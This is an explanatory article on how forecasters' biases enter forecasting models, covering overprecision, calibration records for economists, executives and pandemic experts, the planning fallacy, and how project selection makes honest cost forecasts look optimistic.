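# Biased assumptions in forecasting models: overconfidence, optimism, pessimism and poor historical precedents

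## How does a forecaster's bias get into a model?

A forecasting model is a set of rules that turns data and assumptions into a statement about the future. It can be as simple as a straight line on a chart or as complex as a simulation with thousands of interacting parts. Some models, like those for tomorrow's temperature, use plentiful data. Speculative forecasts address questions with few or no precedents, such as the cost of a new kind of reactor, the course of a new epidemic, or the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most paid work. The data on such questions are often consistent with many answers, and the model's assumptions determine which one it produces. An assumption is anything the model takes as given: its structure, the numbers that go into it (its parameters), the range around a number, or the claim that a past pattern will hold.

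A forecaster's bias gets into a model through the assumptions, which people choose. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) pointed out in *Intuitive Prediction* that intuition shapes even the forecasts produced by a mathematical model, because someone has to pick the variables, decide how strongly each one acts and set the starting values. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) reports that economic forecasters typically feed data into several models and then evaluate and combine the projections, and it describes the models themselves as "simple and subjective approximations of reality". A forecaster's bias can therefore affect the model's forecast, and the model's calculations can amplify it.

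### Random error and bias

An assumption can be wrong without being biased. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with five friends at a shooting arcade who share a rifle and fire one shot each. If all five shots land close together and off target, the team is biased, and an onlooker could predict roughly where a sixth would land. Shots that scatter around the bull's-eye show random error, or noise, which gives the onlooker no basis for predicting where the next shot will miss.

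Averaging forecasts reduces noise but not the bias that forecasters share. If N forecasters share a bias B, and each adds an independent random error with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of their average is B² + s²/N. For example, if forecasters share a bias of dating an event three years too early, and their random errors have a standard deviation of six years, a single forecaster's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is about 6.7 years. Averaging 36 forecasters reduces it to about 3.2 years, but adding more can never bring it below 3. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Bias, Information, Noise*, a related study of four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community,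 found that noise affected accuracy much more than expected, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One bad miss is therefore weak evidence of bias, and it takes several forecasts or forecasters to distinguish bias from noise.

Selection can turn random error into bias. Tong and Feiler (2016), in *A Behavioral Model of Forecasting*, derive this effect for a person who forecasts several options and chooses the one with the highest forecast. Even if each forecast is right on average, the forecast for the chosen option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when error raises its forecast.

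### Where judgement enters

Forecasters use judgement when they choose a model's structure, its parameter values, the ranges around those values and how the values depend on each other, and when they decide to stop revising the model.

A model's structure includes the choice of variables and the form of the equations, such as whether growth continues at a steady rate or levels off. *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems* (2008) reports that teachers of modelling courses at Stanford University and Dartmouth's Tuck School routinely see students build very different models of even simple problems. Modellers usually can't check a model of a business plan against measurements, as an engineer can with a model of a physical object. The order of work can also affect the result. Hämäläinen and Lahtinen (2016), in *Path dependence in Operational Research*, include among the steps that can influence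 a result who joins the team, how the team frames the problem, and which part of the model it specifies first. Remmers, Teuling and Melsen (2024), in *A modeller's fingerprint on hydrodynamic decision support modelling*, interviewed fourteen modellers of water flow and likewise treat a model's output as the product of a path of decisions. Such interviews establish that modellers make these choices, but provide little evidence of the direction in which the choices push the results.

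Parameter values can move a forecast by many years without looking odd. Suppose a technology must improve a thousandfold before it can do a certain job. If it improves by a factor of g each year, that will take ln(1000)/ln(g) years, which is about 17 years at 1.5x a year and 10 at 2x. Counting from 2026, one modeller forecasts 2043 and the other 2036, and each may be able to cite a period of history that fits. Errors in the required improvement matter less. If it were ten times larger, the forecast would move by only 3.3 years at 2x. It would have to be more than 130 times larger to delay the date as much as switching from 2x to 1.5x does. Some estimates are that uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, notes that estimates of the human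 brain's computing capacity, an input to some AI forecasts, span orders of magnitude.

Forecasters can make their ranges too narrow even when they don't want any particular answer. In Tong and Feiler's model, a forecaster imagines a few possible outcomes, usually fewer than seven, and treats their average and spread as those of all the possibilities. But small samples tend to understate spread. With four imagined outcomes, the variance around their own mean is on average three quarters of the true variance, so the forecaster expects a squared error of about that size. Her forecast is that same mean, and its expected squared error is actually five quarters of the true variance. With full knowledge of the possibilities, it would equal the true variance.

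Small errors in a model's parameters tend to cancel if they are independent and compound if they share a source. Many speculative models multiply a chain of factors, such as the number of customers, the share who buy and the price. If a modeller sets each of eight factors 10% too high, which few reviewers would contest, the product is 1.1⁸, or 2.14 times the true value. A pessimistic colleague who sets all eight 10% too low gets 0.43 times the true value. Their results differ fivefold, though neither is more than 10% out on any factor. If each factor were instead equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, independently of the others, the result would land within a quarter of the true value about seven times in ten, and all eight factors would be too high only once in 256 tries. A range that assumes independent errors is therefore far too narrow when the errors have a common source.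 That source may be the modeller's mood or an event in the world, such as a late permit that delays a building, raises its interest bill and postpones its revenue.

A forecaster's bias can enter a model through the decision to stop revising, which gets the least attention. *The path perspective on modelling projects*, by Lahtinen, Guillaume and Hämäläinen, describes how a modelling team can settle on its first approach and look only for refinements to it, or gather evidence selectively to support what it already believes. Modellers also tend to stop checking when the answer matches their expectations. Suppose, as an idealised case, that drafts are equally likely to err early or late, following a normal curve, and that a modeller who expects an early date publishes every early draft but rebuilds each late one from scratch, once. Three quarters of her published dates will be too early, and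 the average will be too early by 0.4 standard deviations, even though she believed every number she entered. A real rebuild reuses much of the old draft, which shrinks the effect. Late adjustments can also make a forecast worse. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, gives the example of a company whose statistical forecast improved accuracy by five percentage points before management review made it worse. It remains unclear how common any of this is. Lahtinen and colleagues, answering a reader, wrote that they knew of no research on how a modeller's experience affects the process.

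### Overconfidence, calibration and coverage

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that are all called "overconfidence". A student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three shows overestimation. A student who guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her shows overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and it shows up in ranges that are too narrow.

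These errors do not generally occur together. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 ten-question quizzes and state how likely they thought each possible score was. On average, participants overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on hard quizzes and underestimated them by 0.22 on easy ones. Placement showed the opposite pattern, with people tending to think they were worse than others at hard tasks and better than others at easy ones. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their estimates of both move towards what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others move further. An apparently overconfident person may therefore be making a sensible guess from poor information. Moore and Healy say their theory has little to offer on overprecision. From here on, "overconfidence" means overprecision, the error that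 most distorts a model's ranges.

Detecting a forecaster's bias requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The corresponding measure for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, and 80% ranges should cover about 80% of outcomes. Low coverage can look like overconfidence when the fault is a biased central estimate. For example, assuming a normal curve, an 80% range of exactly the right width but centred one standard deviation too high catches only about 60% of outcomes.

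### Which way is optimistic?

Forecasters with optimism bias systematically predict better outcomes than those that occur, and forecasters with pessimism bias systematically predict worse ones. Either kind of forecaster can sincerely believe the forecast. Knowingly publishing a biased forecast to gain approval, money or attention is instead strategic misrepresentation, even if the published number is the same.

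People agree that a cheaper bridge is better, but they disagree about whether earlier advanced AI is. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) attract funding and talent and "signal regulatory urgency". By optimistic they mean early. An investor in AI companies might also call an early forecast optimistic, but someone who wants urgent regulation because she expects early AI to be dangerous probably wouldn't call her own forecast that. Errors about the pace of change therefore need neutral words. A forecast of early advanced AI is fast, and it was too fast if the event comes later than forecast. A forecast was too slow if the event comes earlier.

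### Inside view, outside view and anchors

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. In their 1977 report, they described an "internal" and an "external" approach to prediction, which later writers call the inside view and the outside view. A builder taking the inside view goes through the plan and asks what could go wrong. Late materials, a strike and bad weather each seem unlikely, so he leaves each one out. But if there are ten such problems, independent of one another and each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If he took the outside view, he would ask how long buildings of this kind usually take, and he wouldn't need to list the possible problems. The past cases he consults form a reference class, and choosing one is a problem in itself. A forecaster who reasons from only one or a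 few past cases is using a historical analogy.

People who notice that their plan is too optimistic often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky observed that they rarely add enough. The original plan acts as an anchor, a number or case considered first that pulls later estimates towards it. Anchors also narrow ranges, because most people settle on a best guess before they think about the extremes, and then keep the extremes too close to it. Unstated assumptions have a similar effect. An expert who forecasts a firm's revenue usually has normal times in mind, so her range excludes war and depression even though she never decided to exclude them.

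### Why speculative forecasts are the most exposed

Bias can enter any model in all these ways, but data and feedback prevent some of them in ordinary forecasting. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies by Murphy and Winkler of weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature. The outcomes fell outside the ranges almost exactly as often as the forecasters' stated confidence implied. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition, since similar patterns recur and forecasters learn the outcome after each forecast. Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead may see only one or two outcomes in a career.

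People seem to be more overconfident when they know less about a subject. Kahneman and Tversky asked people for 98% ranges for the distance between New Delhi and Peking and for the nearly equal distance between London and Tel Aviv. The true distance should have fallen outside 2% of the ranges, but it fell outside 15% of them for London and Tel Aviv, the familiar pair, and 28% for New Delhi and Peking. Respondents gave wider ranges where they knew less, but not nearly wide enough. A single pair of questions is slight evidence, but it fits the contrast with the weather forecasters.

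Forecasts of artificial general intelligence lack nearly all the checks available for weather forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, none has yet resolved, a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones, and there are few independent models to compare. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. With so many defensible choices, a modeller's bias can affect the result without any single choice being a clear mistake. A reviewer who checks the eight shaded factors one at a time may accept them all and approve a result that is twice as high as it should be.

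## How overconfident are forecasters?

In most of the records researchers have collected, far too few outcomes fall inside forecasters' ranges. The share that does can be used to estimate how much too narrow the ranges are. If errors follow a normal curve centred on the forecast, an 80% range has to extend 1.28 standard deviations to either side. A range half the correct width contains about 48% of outcomes, and one a third of the correct width contains about 33%.

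### Economists and finance chiefs

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economic forecasters to assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as growth below 0% or from 0 to 1%. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 forecasts that the survey has collected since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters had 53% confidence in their accuracy but were correct 23% of the time. When they claimed 100% confidence, they were right about two times in three. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) adds that Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism in the forecasts.

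Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, got more mixed results from the same survey in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). He divided the squared forecast errors for 1982 to 2022 by the variance that each forecaster's probabilities implied, a ratio that should average one. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between two and four, which corresponds to 80% ranges that catch between 64% and 48% of outcomes. For forecasts less than a year ahead it was below one, so forecasters were slightly more accurate than their probabilities implied. Averages over all horizons, like the 53% and 23%, can hide this difference. The margins of error are large, and for inflation they never exclude a ratio of one. Del Negro also warns that results at long horizons depend heavily on the method used to turn bins into a smooth curve.

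Finance chiefs did worse with the stock market. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of market returns from these executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, extended the data to 14,800 forecasts over twelve years and found that the executives' estimates of the return were right on average, so a biased central estimate doesn't explain the misses. Executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not enough, and they missed most often in those periods.

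The sample is smaller than it looks because every executive was forecasting the same market, and ten years contain only about ten one-year returns that don't overlap. One financial crisis can therefore produce thousands of misses at once. McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs* reports, however, that the executives also underestimated the market's swings in calmer periods. The 36% figure would probably change with another decade, but such a large shortfall is hard to attribute to the crisis alone.

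### Political experts, epidemiologists and physicists

In the best-known study of political forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 27,000 expert predictions of events such as whether Quebec would separate from Canada. The experts' average confidence was 80%, according to Macmillan Learning. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, describe the experts as persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own fields. More recently, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found the officials "overwhelmingly overconfident" and especially prone to false positives.

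In April 2020, 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, made four forecasts about COVID-19 for the end of that year. For each, they gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) report in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* that the ranges contained the outcome for 36% of experts on UK deaths, 40% on UK infections, 42% on the worldwide fatality rate and 57% on the UK fatality rate. Among 2,086 members of the public, 8% to 20% gave ranges that contained the outcome, depending on the question.

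Some of the experts' misses came from central estimates that were too low. Their median forecast was 30,000 UK deaths, and the official count was 75,346. But their median for the UK fatality rate was fairly close, at 9.5 deaths per thousand infections against an estimated 11.8, and 43% of their ranges still missed that estimate. The survey's weaknesses are that the experts volunteered through social media, all four questions were about the same epidemic, and three of the four outcomes are themselves estimates.

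Physicists also report error bars that are too narrow. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined past measurements of constants such as the speed of light and counted how often a new measurement differed from the old one by more than 2.3 reported standard deviations. This would happen about 2% of the time if the error bars were accurate. Henrion and Fischhoff found that it happened between 10% and 40% of the time, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999). W. J. Youden had already complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that the gap between two laboratories' values was almost always a large multiple of the error either had stated.

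Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements by their combined uncertainty. Some of the data came from exercises in which many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results. In these exercises, 12% of differences exceeded five standard deviations, whereas a normal curve predicts fewer than one in a million. Because the laboratories worked blind, wishful thinking is an unlikely cause.

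Errors in energy projections had similarly long tails. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a comparison of nearly 400 US Department of Energy projections of 1990 energy demand with actual demand. If the department's low and high cases are read as a 68% range, the errors fit a curve on which almost half of outcomes lie more than two standard deviations from the forecast, compared with 5% on a normal curve. The projections made in 1987 were generally more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the distribution of errors relative to the ranges stayed the same. However, the department never said how likely demand was to fall within its range, and if the low and high cases were only illustrations, the errors would not show overconfidence.

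The table below applies the normal-curve calculation to these results. The last column overstates how narrow the forecasters' ranges were when the central estimates were far off, as they were for COVID-19 deaths.

| Forecasters and subject | Stated confidence | Outcomes caught | Width needed, as a multiple of width given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs, market returns | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
| UK experts, COVID-19 deaths | 75% | 36% | 2.5 |
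| UK experts, UK fatality rate | 75% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Most numerate quarter of the public, COVID-19 deaths | 75% | 16% | 5.7 |
| Physicists, physical constants | 98% | 60–90% | 1.4–2.7 |

### Do the research methods create the overconfidence?

Several psychologists have argued that random error explains at least part of forecasters' apparent overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error in stated probabilities can look like overconfidence. For example, a forecaster might face equal numbers of events with true chances of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and randomly state each chance 10 points too high or too low. The events she calls 90% likely happen 80% of the time, so she looks overconfident. But the events she calls 60% likely happen 70% of the time, and her average stated chance matches the average frequency of 75%, so she has no overall bias.

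This objection weakens the finding that economists who claimed certainty were right only two times in three, because a researcher who looks only at the most confident forecasts will select those with upward slips. It matters much less for the gap between 53% and 23%, because upward and downward slips largely cancel in an average.

Random variation in the width of ranges can also make them contain too few outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges alternate between half the right width and one and a half times the right width. Their average width is correct, but they contain only 71% of outcomes, because the wide ranges capture fewer additional outcomes than the narrow ones lose. That shortfall is 9 points, compared with 44 for the finance chiefs. Soll and Klayman (2004) found this effect in experiments with general-knowledge questions, but concluded that most of the overconfidence came from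 ranges that were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) attributed apparent overconfidence to the choice of questions. Quiz writers tend to prefer questions with surprising answers, and a person whose knowledge is usually reliable will look overconfident on them. When the researchers drew German cities at random and asked which of two was larger, overconfidence largely disappeared. Juslin (1994) reached a similar conclusion about questions that experimenters had picked informally.

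This is a strong criticism of quiz experiments, but it applies poorly to forecast records. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks about the same few quantities every quarter, and nobody chose the stock market's return because it was misleading. Recchia and colleagues fixed their questions before anyone knew the answers. A weaker form of the objection still applies, because researchers are more likely to survey forecasters during a pandemic than in normal times, and forecasts miss more often in unusual periods.

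Measured overconfidence also depends on the form of the answer. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave a range, and the size of the error in ranges depended heavily on how the experimenters asked for them. People may also give narrow ranges to be helpful. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that people balance accuracy against informativeness when they communicate estimates. For example, "between March and the end of next year" is too wide a range to help someone who asks when the builders will finish, even if it is the honest 80% range.

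*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports an experiment that tested for overconfidence without asking people for ranges. It penalized overestimates and underestimates differently. When guessing too low is penalized more, people should raise their guesses, and the less they know, the more they should raise them. Participants adjusted less than their actual knowledge warranted, so overconfidence can affect choices as well as stated ranges.

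The finding that ranges are too narrow therefore holds up against all three objections. The objections do rule out a universal correction, such as doubling every range, because the error varies with the question and how it is asked. This error, called overprecision, may not be a stable trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2024), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, compared people's confidence in forecasting baseball, solving puzzles and guessing weights, and concluded that whether overprecision is consistent across tasks may depend on how it is elicited.

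### Why are some forecasters well calibrated?

Forecasters can avoid overconfidence. Weather forecasters' temperature ranges contained the actual temperature almost exactly as often as they claimed. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, one research team's entry in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, were nearly as well calibrated. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, in which 2,860 people gave probabilities on 344 questions about world events over three years. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 3 percentage points overall, and by 1 point among people who had received brief training and worked in teams. As news came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

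Moore and colleagues list what Tetlock's experts had lacked: rewards for accuracy, training in the use of probabilities, practice, and prompt, unambiguous feedback. The tournament supplied much of this. Its sponsor scored each team with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be calculated as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and exaggerating confidence raises the expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%, so she has a reason to say 70% that a television pundit lacks.

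Scoring also requires forecasters to state numbers. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that nobody can know how well founded a forecaster's confidence is unless the forecaster states it explicitly and it is checked against experience. It adds that intelligence analysts and climate scientists have both resisted stating their confidence explicitly.

Feedback alone doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have seen the official figures every quarter for years. Boutros and colleagues found that finance chiefs widened their ranges considerably after a miss, but the ranges remained far too narrow. Both groups see far fewer separate outcomes than weather forecasters do. A finance chief sees only one annual return a year, and several calm years in a row can make the market seem calmer than it is. Practice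 at stating probabilities may also matter less than it seems. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite a study in which doctors judged patients' chances of survival reasonably well, although doctors don't routinely put numbers on those chances.

The Good Judgment Project's results are only a partial guide to other forecasts. Its participants were volunteers willing to complete about two hours of tests and exercises. They also gave probabilities for listed events, and people are less overconfident when they do that than when they give ranges. The question format can't be the whole explanation, because the weather forecasters were well calibrated when giving ranges.

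Del Negro's data allow the cleanest comparison, because the same economists used the same bins for the same quantities. They were underconfident in forecasts less than a year ahead and overconfident in longer ones. Forecasters looking a short way ahead already have much of the year's data and have seen many similar quarters, but they rely more on their models of the economy as they look further ahead. Del Negro cites research by Patton and Timmermann suggesting that differences between forecasters' models and prior beliefs matter more as the horizon lengthens. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) offers another explanation for errors in this survey, that forecasters trust their private information too much. Under either explanation, good calibration on next quarter's growth is weak evidence of good calibration on growth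 ten years from now.

### How a model narrows its own ranges

A model can produce overconfident ranges even if every number in it was chosen carefully, because the ranges include only the errors that the modeller allows for. Modellers often fix a parameter at a single value, including in models of AI arrival dates. The variances of independent errors add, so if four independent sources of error are equally large and the modeller varies only one, the model's standard deviation is half what it should be. Its 80% ranges then contain about 48% of outcomes.

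Even a modeller who varies every parameter will publish too narrow a range if they treat positively correlated errors as independent. Suppose n errors add up, each has variance s², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the total is ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With eight errors and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.1 times the variance calculated by assuming independence. The published range is then 57% as wide as it should be, and a range meant to contain 80% of outcomes contains 53%. For factors that multiply, the same formula applies to their logarithms.

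The largest omission from a forecast range is often the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. Suppose that a market will be worth about 160 in ten years if it keeps growing steadily and about 100 if growth levels off, that each forecast has a standard deviation of 15, and that the evidence favours neither. A modeller who assumes that growth levels off will publish an 80% range of 81 to 119. That range will contain the actual value 80% of the time if growth does level off and almost never if it doesn't, so its true coverage is about 40%. Using more data to estimate her curve's parameters more precisely would narrow the range without making the curve more likely to be right.

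Risk assessors have published ranges of this kind for chemicals that may cause cancer. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that the standard upper limit on a chemical's potency reflects only the chance variation in a laboratory test and assumes that one particular model of how risk rises with dose is correct. Someone who reads it as a 95% limit on the risk itself will be too confident, even if the statistics are correct.

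Modellers can include rival structures that they know about, but some errors come from sources nobody has thought of. Bailey describes how physicists at the Large Electron Positron collider spent about five years measuring the mass of the Z boson particle before they discovered that local trains were affecting the results. Current leaking from the electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing the collider's magnetic field. Repeating the measurements under the same conditions would not have averaged out this error.

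Omissions like these make extreme misses far more common than they would be if forecast ranges were only slightly too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter model them by treating the ratio of the true standard deviation to the stated one as uncertain. In a simple version, half of a modeller's stated standard deviations are correct and the other half should be three times as large. Outcomes more than four stated standard deviations from the forecast then occur about once in eleven forecasts, instead of about once in 16,000 if all the stated standard deviations were correct.

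## Why do forecasts of projects and growth come out too favourable?

When forecasts of a project's duration and cost are wrong, they are mostly too low, and many forecasts of economic growth err mostly by being too high. A range that is simply too narrow can miss in either direction. Optimism among forecasters is the obvious explanation for the one-sided errors, but the way projects are selected, or events after the forecast, can also make approved projects disappoint even when every forecaster was honest and right on average.

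### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested for it among 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were finishing their honours theses. The students' best estimates for submitting averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers also asked when the students would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted when the records ended, so they understate the delay.

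Although the forecasts were biased, students who predicted later dates generally did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

In a second study, students named tasks they meant to finish within the week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days and reported taking 10.7. For the other tasks, the figures were 5.0 and 9.2 days. On average, the students were 74% certain of meeting their academic forecasts, but they met 37% of them. The researchers told some students in advance that they would compare predictions with results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to impress the researchers probably doesn't explain the forecasts.

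Professionals also underestimate how long their work will take. Buehler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which engineers consistently did this for equipment overhauls in power stations. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists studies that found the same for personal, academic and work tasks.

### Why people discount their own delays

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for the project made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3%, and problems with earlier projects 1%.

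When the researchers asked, most of the students could remember being late, but they attributed their own delays to more temporary and specific causes than they gave for a friend's. A student who blames last term's late essay on a broken printer sees no reason to allow extra time for this term's essay if the printer now works. Her excuse may be true, but she overlooks the other things that could go wrong. This evidence is limited because the students chose which delays to describe and may have picked unusual ones.

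An experiment with 123 students suggests that remembering past delays isn't enough to make predictions accurate. The students had one or two weeks to complete an hour-long computer exercise, and the computer recorded when each of them finished. Those who received no special instructions predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which was about a day before. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also described how, given their past experience, they might end up finishing at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

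The third group's forecasts were unbiased but no more accurate than the other groups'. The typical error, early or late, was about two days in all three groups, because some students in the third group had become too pessimistic. Copying their own record exactly would not have helped the students either. They usually finished a day before the deadline, but they finished this exercise well before it, so a forecast based on that record would have been much too late on average.

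Outsiders can be too pessimistic. In the last study, 123 other students predicted when members of the first group would finish the exercise. Their forecasts averaged 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too long, while the people doing the work had underestimated their time by 1.3 days.

### How large are cost overruns?

Famous construction disasters are a poor guide to the size of the problem. Buehler and colleagues recount that planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to be complete in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. People remember it because the overrun was so large. The best-known systematic records come from Bent Flyvbjerg and his associates, who studied transport infrastructure. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) reports that, on average, the projects in those records cost more and brought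 smaller benefits than planners had forecast.

Average cost overruns vary widely between studies. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites one study that found 8% for Norwegian roads and another that found 135% for roads funded by US development aid.

Researchers also disagree about which estimate to compare with the final cost. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui stress that planners deliberately change projects during design, so a comparison with an early estimate counts the extra cost of choosing a longer tunnel as an overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues hold that the right baseline is the estimate in use when someone decided to build. But as Eliasson points out, it is usually hard to say when a decision became irrevocable in practice.

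In Eliasson's Swedish data, the size of the cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. Sweden's government lists transport projects in a twelve-year plan, and each project needs further approval before construction starts. Between entering the plan and being ready to build, projects' estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average. Among the 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs exceeded the estimate at the go-ahead decision by only 4% on average. A project that followed both averages would enter the plan at 100, get its go-ahead at nearly 160 and cost about 166, which is an overrun of 66% against the first estimate and 4% against the second. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, argues that the effective decision comes early, because the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan.

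The choice of baseline also affects how types of project compare. In the table below, rail looks worse than road when the baseline is the last national plan before the go-ahead, but not when the baseline is the go-ahead itself.

| Swedish projects finished 2004–2022 | Average overrun on last plan | Average overrun on go-ahead estimate | Median overrun on go-ahead estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 9% | 4% | 1% |
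| Rail | 15% | 4% | 0% |

Cost estimates rose by an average of 60% during planning, but a minority of projects with huge increases pulled up that average. For half of the projects, the estimate rose by 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost, which is lower than its average cost because costs can rise much further than they can fall.

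A planner can underestimate how long a project will take without being optimistic about any single task. Suppose a task has a 70% chance of taking 10 days, a 20% chance of taking 20 days and a 10% chance of taking 40 days. Its most likely duration is 10 days, but its average duration is 15. A planner who adds up the most likely durations of twenty such tasks, done one after another, will forecast 200 days. The expected total is 300 days, and if the task durations are independent, the chance of finishing within 200 is less than one in a thousand.

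Costs can also rise to meet the forecast. Eliasson observes that project managers tend to treat the first estimate as a budget and have little incentive to look for savings below it. Landowners and local authorities whose cooperation a project needs can demand additions because they know the government is unlikely to cancel it. Suppose a project would cost either 90 or 110, with equal probability, but its managers spend 100 even when 90 would be enough. Its average cost is then 105, although the forecast of 100 was unbiased when the planner made it. Students in the study of everyday tasks similarly used the time they had. When they finished an assignment closely followed its deadline, with a correlation of 0.82, but their predictions were only weakly related to the deadline.

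### Selection can make honest forecasts look optimistic

Flyvbjerg argued that honest errors would scatter more evenly around zero, so if most surprises are unfavourable, there must be another cause, such as psychological bias or deliberate misstatement. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that this doesn't follow if the forecasts influenced which projects went ahead. The option with the highest forecast tends to be one whose forecast is too high, as Tong and Feiler showed for a person choosing between options.

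Choosing the project with the highest estimated benefits can lead to a large overestimate, even when the analyst is unbiased. For example, an analyst might estimate the benefits of ten projects that would each produce benefits worth 100, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate will average about 131. The expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two projects and 2.5 with a hundred.

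Real differences between projects reduce the overestimate for the one that looks best, because that project is then more likely to actually be good. If true values and errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations t and s respectively, the expected overestimate for the best-looking of ten projects is 1.54 × s²/√(s² + t²). When s is 20, this is 31 if all the projects have the same true value (t = 0), 22 if t is 20, and 14 if t is 40.

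Eliasson and Fosgerau prove a more general version, in which a higher predicted payoff makes a project more likely to go ahead, but politics or chance may also play a part. Even if the predictions for all candidates are right on average, those for the approved projects are too high on average. Raising the required payoff increases this overestimate, but it also improves the average approved project. A government whose projects regularly disappoint may therefore still be choosing much better than it would at random.

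One simulation tested whether selection could produce overruns of a realistic size, using 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's plan. It treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced about 30%. Competition also affected the size of the bias. In a simulation with errors of 40% in which only one candidate in ten was selected, forecast costs were almost 40% too low and forecast benefits almost 30% too high. For comparison, a review of 21 studies of real projects found average cost overruns between 0% and 50%.

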